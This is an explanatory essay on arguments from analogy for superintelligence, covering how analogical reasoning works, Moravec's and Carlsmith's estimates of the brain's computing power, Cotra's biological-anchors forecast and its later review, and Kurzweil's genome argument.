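# Arguments for superintelligence from brains, computers and organisms, and their critics

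## The claims under criticism and how an argument from analogy works

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that people will build such a system, perhaps soon after machines reach the human level, and that human history will then change beyond recognition. They had no superintelligence to observe, so they reasoned largely from brains, genomes, the evolution of species and living cells. Critics reply that these things differ from computers and AI systems in the respects that matter, and that the predictions assume more knowledge of minds than anyone has.

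### Superintelligence, singularity and intelligence explosion

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. A machine that beats everyone at chess but does nothing else does not qualify. The definition leaves open whether the intellect runs on one computer, a network or living tissue, and whether it has experiences. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but Bostrom excluded them because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a brain does, such as hold a conversation in real time.

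The word "singularity" is older. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in his memorial essay *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with his friend about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the term its present sense by making superhuman intelligence central to it. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

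Later accounts differ on causes and dates, but Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that all the careful ones include acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity in history. Eden traced the singularity metaphor to black holes, whose interior no outside observer can see. He also distinguished machines becoming superintelligent from people becoming superintelligent by merging with their technology, two scenarios that the press often confuses. The disputed analogies mostly concern the first scenario.

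Most accounts of the machine scenario depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps speeding up until machines far surpass people. Recursive self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, because AI could help build its successors for decades while each improvement was harder to achieve than the last.

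In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates how long a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take at different growth rates. It would take almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Most authors therefore have something faster than exponential growth in mind, usually hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its starting level within 18 months.

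The statistician I. J. Good coined "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s to describe what would follow once machines could design better machines. Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated from accelerating trends in technology, popularized the idea of the singularity. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing power this would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's argument as a question about growth rates, and Bostrom's book set out the whole case in detail.

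Some of them said openly that they were relying on analogy. Moravec wrote that his estimates "will depend on analogy and extrapolation". Vinge, asking what would happen a month or two after the singularity, answered "I have only analogies to point to" and named the rise of humankind. He reasoned that animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals.

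### Source, target and cause

Whether reasoning like Vinge's is good depends on what makes an analogy strong. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A brain and a chip look nothing alike, but the analogy between them may still be good if neurons affect one another the way circuits do.

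An argument from analogy draws a conclusion from a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form. A source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Since the Earth supports life, he thought it "not unreasonable" to think that they do too.

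In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed writing such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The rows show the similarities and differences between the two, and each column shows how the features of one thing are related, especially which cause which. Her main requirement is that, in the source, the shared features be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. The moons in Reid's list lend support only if having a moon helps a planet sustain life.

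Hesse also required that the target not lack anything essential to the source. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction with the help of an analogy to flowing fluid. They later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. On Hesse's view, the analogy then became unacceptable, because conservation is central to how fluids behave.

Counting similarities is not enough to judge an argument from analogy. We also need to know what causes what, because a similarity can count against the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is cold, like Antarctica, but 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer. Counting similarities would therefore favour life on Mars today over life on ancient Mars. But cold hinders life, so this similarity weakens the case for life on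 Mars today.

Hesse's conditions are probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Metal points attract laboratory electricity, and Franklin inferred that they might also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve shared properties and attraction to metal points. He was right, but he wanted the inference tested: "Let the experiment be made." The pharmacologist Schaumann reasoned similarly in 1934, when a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, as only morphine had done before. He guessed that the compound might also kill pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this.

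The philosopher Paul Bartha's more recent account keeps the sound parts of Hesse's. An advocate must state how the known similarities are connected to the conclusion in the source, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A difference between source and target therefore counts as a disanalogy only if it bears on the conclusion. For example, brains are wet and computers are dry, but this matters to an argument about thinking only if wetness contributes to thinking.

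Nobody has found a general rule that separates good analogical arguments from bad ones, and the usual guidelines can conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument "not unplausible" because its conclusion was so modest. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the other planets. Both had a point, and their disagreement depends on how strong a conclusion one wants the analogy to support.

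### What birds could tell the builders of aeroplanes

Writers on superintelligence use an analogy to show that something is possible, to estimate a quantity, or to predict a course of events. Each of these uses requires stronger evidence than the one before. Birds and aeroplanes are a convenient example because the history of powered flight is well known.

An existence proof is an actual example showing that something is possible, without showing how, when or at what cost people can make it. In 1850, birds were an existence proof that a body heavier than air could fly. It did not matter that birds have feathers and grow from eggs, because the question was whether the laws of nature allow such flight at all. An existence proof covers only what the example itself can do. Birds showed that a creature of a few kilograms could fly at the speed of a bird, but not that a machine could carry two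 hundred passengers or fly faster than sound.

Suppose an engineer had wanted to use a bird to work out how powerful an aeroplane's engine should be. The engineer would have needed a rule for scaling up the bird's power. The obvious rule, a constant amount of power per kilogram, is wrong even for flyers of identical shape. Lift grows with wing area and the square of speed, but wing area grows only as the two-thirds power of weight. A heavier flyer must therefore go faster, in proportion to the sixth root of its weight, and the power it needs grows as weight to the power 7/6. A flyer a thousand times heavier needs about 3,200 times the power, or roughly three times as much per kilogram. Even this corrected figure would have given the engineer only a rough idea, because an aeroplane has rigid wings and a propeller.

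Estimates by analogy have sometimes succeeded when someone knew a law that governed both the source and the target. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, recognised the effect from mountains on Earth, and worked out a reasonable figure for the height of the lunar mountains. He could do this because light and shadow follow the same geometry in both places. Engineers have used water in pipes to work out the stresses in a planned structure, since the same equations describe both.

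Birds had been flying for more than a hundred million years by 1903, but nothing about them indicated when people would first build a powered aircraft that flew. That date depended on petrol engines, experiments with gliders, and the persistence of the Wright brothers. To forecast a course of events by analogy, one needs a source with a history of its own, driven by causes that are also at work in the target. The evolution of birds does not meet this condition, because it was driven by natural selection, which does not drive the invention of aircraft.

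The example is also a problem for sceptics. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a doubter, before the aeroplane, responding to a forecast that flight will arrive at about the time engines match bird muscles in power for their weight. The doubter objects that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them, so inventors might have to breed flying machines in the same way, through repeated crashes. These objections sound sensible, but the Wrights still flew. They had to control their own machine, which did not require explaining how birds control their flight. Not understanding the source makes it hard to infer the target's specifications, but it does not show that nobody can build the target.

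The same limits apply to minds. The human brain proves that matter can be arranged to think as well as a human does. The brain is not superintelligent, so it doesn't prove that superintelligence is possible, and that claim needs a further argument. The brain alone is even further from settling how many operations per second a thinking machine needs, or when someone will build one.

### Ceglowski's six premises

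Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and essayist, gave a compact and very rude statement of the criticism at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016. The text of the talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), lists what a listener must accept for Bostrom's argument to go through:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, which people with enough knowledge could copy in electronics.
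3. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become smaller and faster by several orders of magnitude.
5. An artificial mind would work on the time scale of electronics, in microseconds where a brain takes hours.
6. Whatever goals an AI has, it will want to improve itself, and will do so again and again.

The list is fair, and its author accepts much of it. He supports the third premise on Bostrom's behalf with his own analogy. The cheetah might have seemed as fast as anything could go until people built motorcycles, which evolution could not have produced directly. This is a decent argument about possibility. The first two premises also concern possibility, and the fourth rests on the physical limits of computation.

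The first four premises could all be true without an intelligence explosion ever taking place. The difficulties lie in the fifth, which infers how fast a mind will grow from how fast a chip runs, and the sixth, which predicts how an unbuilt machine will behave. Thorstad similarly argues that anyone who forecasts explosive growth needs many excellent reasons for so large a claim, and that it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that the evidence does not exclude it.

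Ceglowski opens with a comparison to the first atomic bomb test. Before the test in 1945, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei, forced together hard enough, can fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle and release 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, so the physicists had to find out whether the reaction could sustain itself. After an analysis, they decided that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Ceglowski says they were confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He thinks that nobody understands minds nearly so well.

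This is hard to dispute as a point about evidence. Fusion in the air sustains itself only if it releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it, and physicists could estimate both rates. An intelligence explosion continues only if each improvement makes the next one come quickly enough, and no established law relates a designer's intelligence to that of the thing it designs. But the Los Alamos physicists used their laws to rule out a catastrophe. Without such laws for minds, Ceglowski cannot rule out an intelligence explosion, and Bostrom cannot calculate that one will occur.

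## Dating human-level AI by the computing power of the brain

Many forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by working out when computers will match the brain's computing power. They estimate how many operations per second a machine would need to do a brain's work, extend the past trend in the price of computing, and find the year when someone could afford that machine. Even a correct estimate gives the right date only if someone knows how to build the rest of the system by then.

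### From the retina to the whole brain

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) began with the human retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job programmers had already learned to do. The retina is less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and it holds about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several other kinds of cells to about a million nerve fibres that lead into the brain. Each fibre signals differences in light across one patch of the image or over time, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, so it makes about 10 million detections a second.

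Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina's 10 million detections a second takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec put the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, at about 100,000 times the retina's. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

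The first half of Moravec's calculation is a good argument from analogy, because the retina and the program do the same job and he could measure how much computation the program needed. In the second half, he assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much computation as a cubic millimetre of retina. Nobody could check that, because nobody had programs that did what most of the brain does.

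The estimate depends heavily on how the retina is scaled up to the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead of volume and got 10¹³ operations a second. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The round numbers in his 1998 text, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, would have given a factor of only 1,000 and a total of 10¹², a hundredth of the figure he got from volume.

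Moravec's estimate assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, and he wrote that this was probably too few to simulate a real one, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time. Simulating a particular brain in detail would take far more computing power.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against its memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, the ratio typical of ordinary computers. The check is weak because Moravec assumed that a synapse stores about a byte.

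Moravec's dates for human-level AI changed with his estimates of the brain's computing power and his view of who would pay for the machine. In the 1970s he estimated that the brain performs 10¹² operations a second, and thought that a project on the scale of Apollo could build a machine that powerful in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In his 1988 book he projected that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010, and Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, reads the book as predicting human-level AI around then. Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to have the same power by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he revised the figure to 10¹⁴ and expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by about 2030.

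The hardware arrived earlier than predicted. Moravec noted that several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech did it in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintoshes for about six million dollars. (Yudkowsky gives the year as 2008, which seems too late.) None of these machines had anything like human intelligence. Robotics researchers could not get time on them, and the robots that Moravec's own company was building ran on about a billion operations a second, which he reckoned was the brainpower of a guppy. The robots could steer themselves by sight. By 2010 there was still no human-level AI on a computer of any speed.

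In Moravec's defence, hardly anyone had tried. He had written in 1998 that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person when real people were so cheap, and that AI research would have to wait for prices to fall. But his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. He joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The computers of the 1970s were too slow even for basic vision, as Moravec argued, but McCarthy was right that speed would not be enough.

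### Whether the brain performs operations at all

A more basic objection is that brains do not perform operations. On this view, "the brain is a computer" is only a metaphor, so brains have no computing speed to measure.

In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, the philosopher Corey Maley (2022) argues that the brain is probably a computer in the literal sense. The mathematical theory of computation cannot settle the matter, because it describes what computers can do without specifying which physical things are computers. Maley compares it to number theory, which can be used to determine whether a number is prime but not how many clouds are in a photograph.

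Maley therefore looks at what real computing devices have in common, from the abacus and the slide rule to the laptop. They all manipulate representations through a mechanism that responds only to the physical property that does the representing. A digital computer, for example, might store the number 86 as a row of high and low voltages, one for each binary digit. Changing the voltages in the right way is computing, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not, and neither is rubbing out the top half of a chalked "86" to leave something like "00".

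An analogue computer represents a quantity by the size of another quantity, without using digits. For example, it could store 86 as 86 volts. Maley thinks that brains mostly work like this, and gives the example of a moth escaping a bat. The moth's ear produces nerve pulses that come faster as the bat's calls get louder, so the pulse rate represents how near the bat is. The moth steers away when the rate is low, and closes its wings or flies erratically when it is high.

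This makes "the brain computes" a claim that evidence could refute. It would be false if neurons did not represent anything, or if the brain's mechanisms did not work on the properties that represent things. Maley accepts that researchers disagree about what counts as a representation, and that much of what neurons do, such as keeping themselves alive, is not computing. Some critics object that a computer must run software, which brains do not seem to do, but Maley answers that analogue computers do not need software.

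His argument supports the analogy but does not justify Moravec's unit. A slide rule computes, but it would be odd to ask how many operations per second it performs. If the brain is an analogue computer, the sensible question is how many operations a digital machine would need to do the same tasks.

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He measured computing in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on a computer, and compared the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge "equals" makes little sense. You can still study it to find a number of bricks that would be enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer.

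Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He gave most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. The most common kind multiplies the number of synapses by the average rate at which pulses reach each one and by the number of operations assumed per pulse. With 10¹⁵ synapses, one pulse per second and one FLOP per pulse, the estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. Carlsmith found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ was needed.

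He put less weight on scaling up from the retina, because the rest of the brain may differ from it and because programs that detect edges may not reproduce everything the retina does. Moravec chose the retina because it is well understood, but some neural-network models of retinal neurons suggest higher estimates of its computing power than his.

Most of the spread in published estimates comes from disagreement over how much a single neuron computes. Moravec's total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, while a total of 10¹⁵ FLOPs spread over 100 billion neurons allows each one 10,000. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations for each pulse at a synapse to cover possible interactions in the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its signals, which raised his upper estimate for the brain to 10¹⁹. The philosopher Paul Thagard suggested counting proteins as processors and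 reached 10²¹. Researchers cannot yet decide between these views by experiment, because they cannot record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once to see what the cell does with realistic input.

Better instruments may not be enough to show how the brain processes information. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, an early home-computer chip. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to treat all estimates of the brain's computing power with caution.

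If his range is right, the hardware for running a human-level mind already existed when he wrote, though nobody had the program. A single V100 chip performed about 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second and cost around $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Modern AI developers create programs by training neural networks on examples, which takes far more computing than running the trained network. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label a picture and took a billion times as many to train. The language model GPT-3, the largest AI system of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOPs to train. One V100 running continuously at full speed would have needed about 32 years.

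In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for enough computing to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. She did not know how much computing this would take, so she made several estimates by comparing it with things in biology, which she called anchors.

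Cotra's main anchors start from the speed of the brain. The AI researcher Rohin Shah outlined the calculation roughly this way in a summary posted beneath the report. The brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, and Cotra allowed ten times that for a network using the algorithms of 2020. Such a network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with about 10¹¹ in GPT-3. Experiments with smaller networks suggested that the number of training examples must grow roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 10¹³ examples. Processing each example for one second at 10¹⁶ FLOPs a second takes 10²⁹ FLOPs. Cotra's own figure was about 10³⁰.

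One second per example may be far too short. Someone training an AI to predict the next word can tell at once whether it succeeded, but someone training it to run a scientific project may have to wait years. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon and considered values from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The choice of horizon can multiply the total computation by up to a billion, so she divided the range into three anchors.

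The lifetime anchor treats a human childhood and youth as the training run. A brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOPs, ten times what GPT-3 took. If so little were enough, AI companies should have been close to developing transformative AI by accident. Cotra raised the figure considerably, because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, but still gave it little weight.

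For the evolution anchor, she added up the computing done by every nervous system since the first neurons appeared. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives the total as 10⁴¹ FLOPs, which is 10¹⁶ seconds times 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment times 10⁵ FLOPs a second for each animal. The figure for each animal is that of a nematode worm, because other animals hardly affect the total. Another anchor assumes the AI has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

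The table shows the typical requirement under each anchor, from an explainer by the research group Epoch AI, and the weights Shah reports.

| Anchor | Comparison | Median FLOPs to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Same, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
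| Long horizon | Same, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

She then projected three trends that together determine effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently current algorithms use it. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

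The result was a 10 percent chance that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and nearly 80 percent by 2100. Cotra thought that the obstacles her model left out, such as a shortage of data, roughly balanced the omitted shortcuts. She rounded her median for transformative AI to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she wrote that the model's dates had been close to her overall view when she published them.

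The raw anchors span 17 powers of ten, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, but the estimated date is much less sensitive to the assumptions than the compute requirement is. From 2025 on, Cotra's three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so each power of ten takes about two and a half years. When Alexander changed the weights, the spending limit and several growth rates to values he found more believable, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

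### What the brain leaves out

Yudkowsky rejected all of this in a long and very scornful dialogue, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", in which he argues with Moravec, with an unnamed forecaster who has added up the computations of evolution, and with Open Philanthropy. He objects that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing it takes to make a mind at each level of knowledge. Forecasters could graph the available computing power, but they had no graph of knowledge, and nobody knew how much computing any given state of knowledge would require.

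The brain is one data point, showing how much computing evolution's design uses. Yudkowsky compares dating human-level AI by the brain's computing power to dating it by the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison looks silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks comparing computations looks better only because we don't know how brains and future AIs use them.

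Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist estimates when ships will be as big as the Moon. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 200 metres long. If one assumes that ships double in length every 18 years, and underestimates the Moon's diameter tenfold, the estimate is 2052. Alexander admits that he fudged the numbers to get Cotra's year.

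The ship is a worse analogy than the brain, though, because size has nothing to do with why the Moon stays in space, while computing power does affect how well AI systems perform. By 2020 researchers had shown that language models improve predictably as developers train larger ones on more data. Using more watts has no such effect, except where the extra power runs more computing. Cotra therefore had a reason to expect more computing to bring more ability, but much less reason to think that the brain indicated how much would be needed.

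Yudkowsky thought that human-level AI would eventually need less computing power than the brain uses. One of his reasons is that a fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their steps in turn, but many slow processors cannot in general imitate a fast one. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so the brain must complete a quick act of perception in about 100 successive steps. Chips can do billions of steps in a row. A task that takes a brain a lot of computation might therefore take a chip with the right program only a little.

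He also attacked Cotra's assumption that algorithms improve at a steady rate. He argued that running that rate backwards leads to the absurd conclusion that the techniques of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional in 2016.

Alexander cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's comparison of better algorithms and better hardware in computer chess. With later algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the computing. With later hardware, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware looks much more important. But almost no amount of extra hardware would have brought the old programs up to the 2015 standard. The value of better algorithms therefore depends on whether one measures progress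 towards an old goal or a new one, such as human-level AI.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Yudkowsky had mistaken the model's purpose. Karnofsky argued that the model gives a rough latest date for transformative AI. Training one enormous network by brute force is probably not the cleverest way to make such AI, but once someone can afford to do it, someone will probably either do it or find a cheaper way. Cheaper methods of the kind Yudkowsky expected would bring AI sooner, which is consistent with the model's latest date.

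This is a good defence of the method, but it fits the published forecast less well. A latest date of 2052 is compatible with AI in 2027 or in 2050, and the difference matters to someone deciding how urgently to act. Cotra had also treated the median as a central estimate, not a limit. And the bound holds only if brute force would work at all, which Yudkowsky also doubted. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, made as large as Cotra's model required, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

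He added that forecasters always seem to place human-level AI about thirty years ahead, an observation known as Platt's law. Cotra's median was 32 years away. The match was suspicious but hardly refuted her estimate, because Moravec's 1988 forecast was for only 22 years ahead, and a sound method could also give an answer of about thirty years.

### How the forecast turned out

By 2026 Cotra's median looked much too late, and Alexander (2026) asked why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on John Crox's review, which compared Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of it with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The models had predicted that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Computing power alone grew 3.6-fold a year in the largest training runs, and algorithms became about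 3.0 times as efficient each year.

Cotra was roughly right about spending and prices, but she did not account for companies training models for longer. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 percent a year but which improved by about 200 percent. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between her predicted overall growth rate and the actual one.

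This error can be traced to Cotra's main evidence, a study of image classifiers which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers could not work on that goal as directly. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task, and that it is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet was an easy task. Christiano's chess comparison suggested the same thing. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had focused on the wrong things.

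The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the date. Alexander puts the gap at about 12 orders of magnitude, roughly from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOPs to 10³⁵. Counting from 2020, constant 3.6-fold annual growth would close it in about 22 years, in 2042, and 10.7-fold growth in about 12, in 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow after 2025. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

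By contrast, a mistake about the brain would have done less harm. Suppose the brain's work takes 100 times more computing than Cotra thought. The network would need 100 times as many parameters and about 40 times as many examples, so training would take about 4,000 times as much computing. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that delays the date by about six and a half years. Critics found the biological part of the model, with its nematodes and genomes, easiest to mock, but it mattered less than the growth rate, which came from a single study.

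Alexander partly defends the forecast. He argues that scaling neural networks continued to work, that no wholly new approach replaced it, and that correcting one or two numbers would have made the forecast very good. He also says the strange anchors did little damage, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days. Yet the model had given less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving as early as forecasters now expect. Even Cotra's most aggressive settings put the median at 2040, according to the table in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

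Some readers objected that this is too lenient a judgment of the model. Cotra counted the computing used in training, but since 2024 much of the progress has come from "reasoning" models, which do more computing while they work on each answer. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 percent within a year. They say that this and similar gains came largely without larger training runs. The objectors see this as the kind of unforeseen route that Yudkowsky had predicted. They add that the guesses in the middle don't become reliable just because the extreme ones cancel out.

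Alexander considers the change too small to count as a new approach, at least on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers can usually count a new method afterwards as algorithmic progress, expressed as a multiple of effective compute. But Cotra could not have used a term for algorithmic progress to predict in 2020 which discoveries were coming, which was Yudkowsky's complaint.

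Yudkowsky was also wrong about some things, including that networks descended from GPT-3 would stall soon after it. But he had argued that if the existing approach was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look for a faster one and probably find it, so AI would come sooner than Cotra thought either way. He was right that the date should be earlier. People who attack analogies between brains and computers usually want to show that human-level AI is far off, as Ceglowski did. Yudkowsky, the harshest critic of the analogy in this dispute, expected AI sooner than its defenders did. Showing that an estimate rests on a poor analogy removes a reason to believe the date, but does not show whether the true date is later or earlier.

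Forecasts have remained unstable. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, moved its forecast dates later. Isshiki (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the group's model then gave dates of May 2031 for AI that can write software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence, partly because of limits on electricity, data centres and chips. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026 moved the dates much earlier. All the contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

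If they are right, faster algorithms cannot fully explain Cotra's error. Seven years of 10.7-fold annual growth from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOPs gives about 10³⁰ in 2027. That is more than the lifetime anchor requires but a hundred times less than the shortest of the brain-sized training runs. Unless growth has sped up sharply since 2025, most of the biological estimates would also have been too high. The AI Futures Project bases its new dates mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one AI company, rather than on a comparison with the brain.

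## Kurzweil's use of the genome and of evolutionary history

A machine as powerful as a brain would still need a program. Kurzweil argued that this program can't be impossibly long, because the genome contains the brain's design and is short. He also argued that people would find the program soon, because technology continues an acceleration that began with the first living things.

### From three billion base pairs to a million lines of code

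Kurzweil presented the genome argument at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. According to the journalist Priya Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, he started from the three billion base pairs of human DNA. Each position has one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounded to about 800 million. Much of the sequence is repetitive, and he thought that lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding any information, would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain. Those 25 million bytes equal a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line.

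Kurzweil's estimates of the compressed genome varied. He put the genetic information for the brain at only 12 million bytes in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), and the whole genome at 50 to 100 million bytes in a talk (Kurzweil 2007). The variation hardly affects his argument, since he only wanted to show that the brain's design is no bigger than programs that companies already write. He remarked that the compressed genome is smaller than Microsoft Word.

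In the 2007 talk, Kurzweil distinguished the brain's design from the finished brain. He estimated that recording the state of a mature brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes. He compared the genome to the formula for the Mandelbrot set, which has only six characters but generates a picture that shows new detail however far one zooms in. His biological example was the cerebellum, which helps people learn skills such as catching a ball. Four types of neuron form a module, which is repeated about ten billion times with random variations as the brain develops. Kurzweil thought the instructions for this fit into tens of thousands of bytes. The child's experience then fills the system with useful information.

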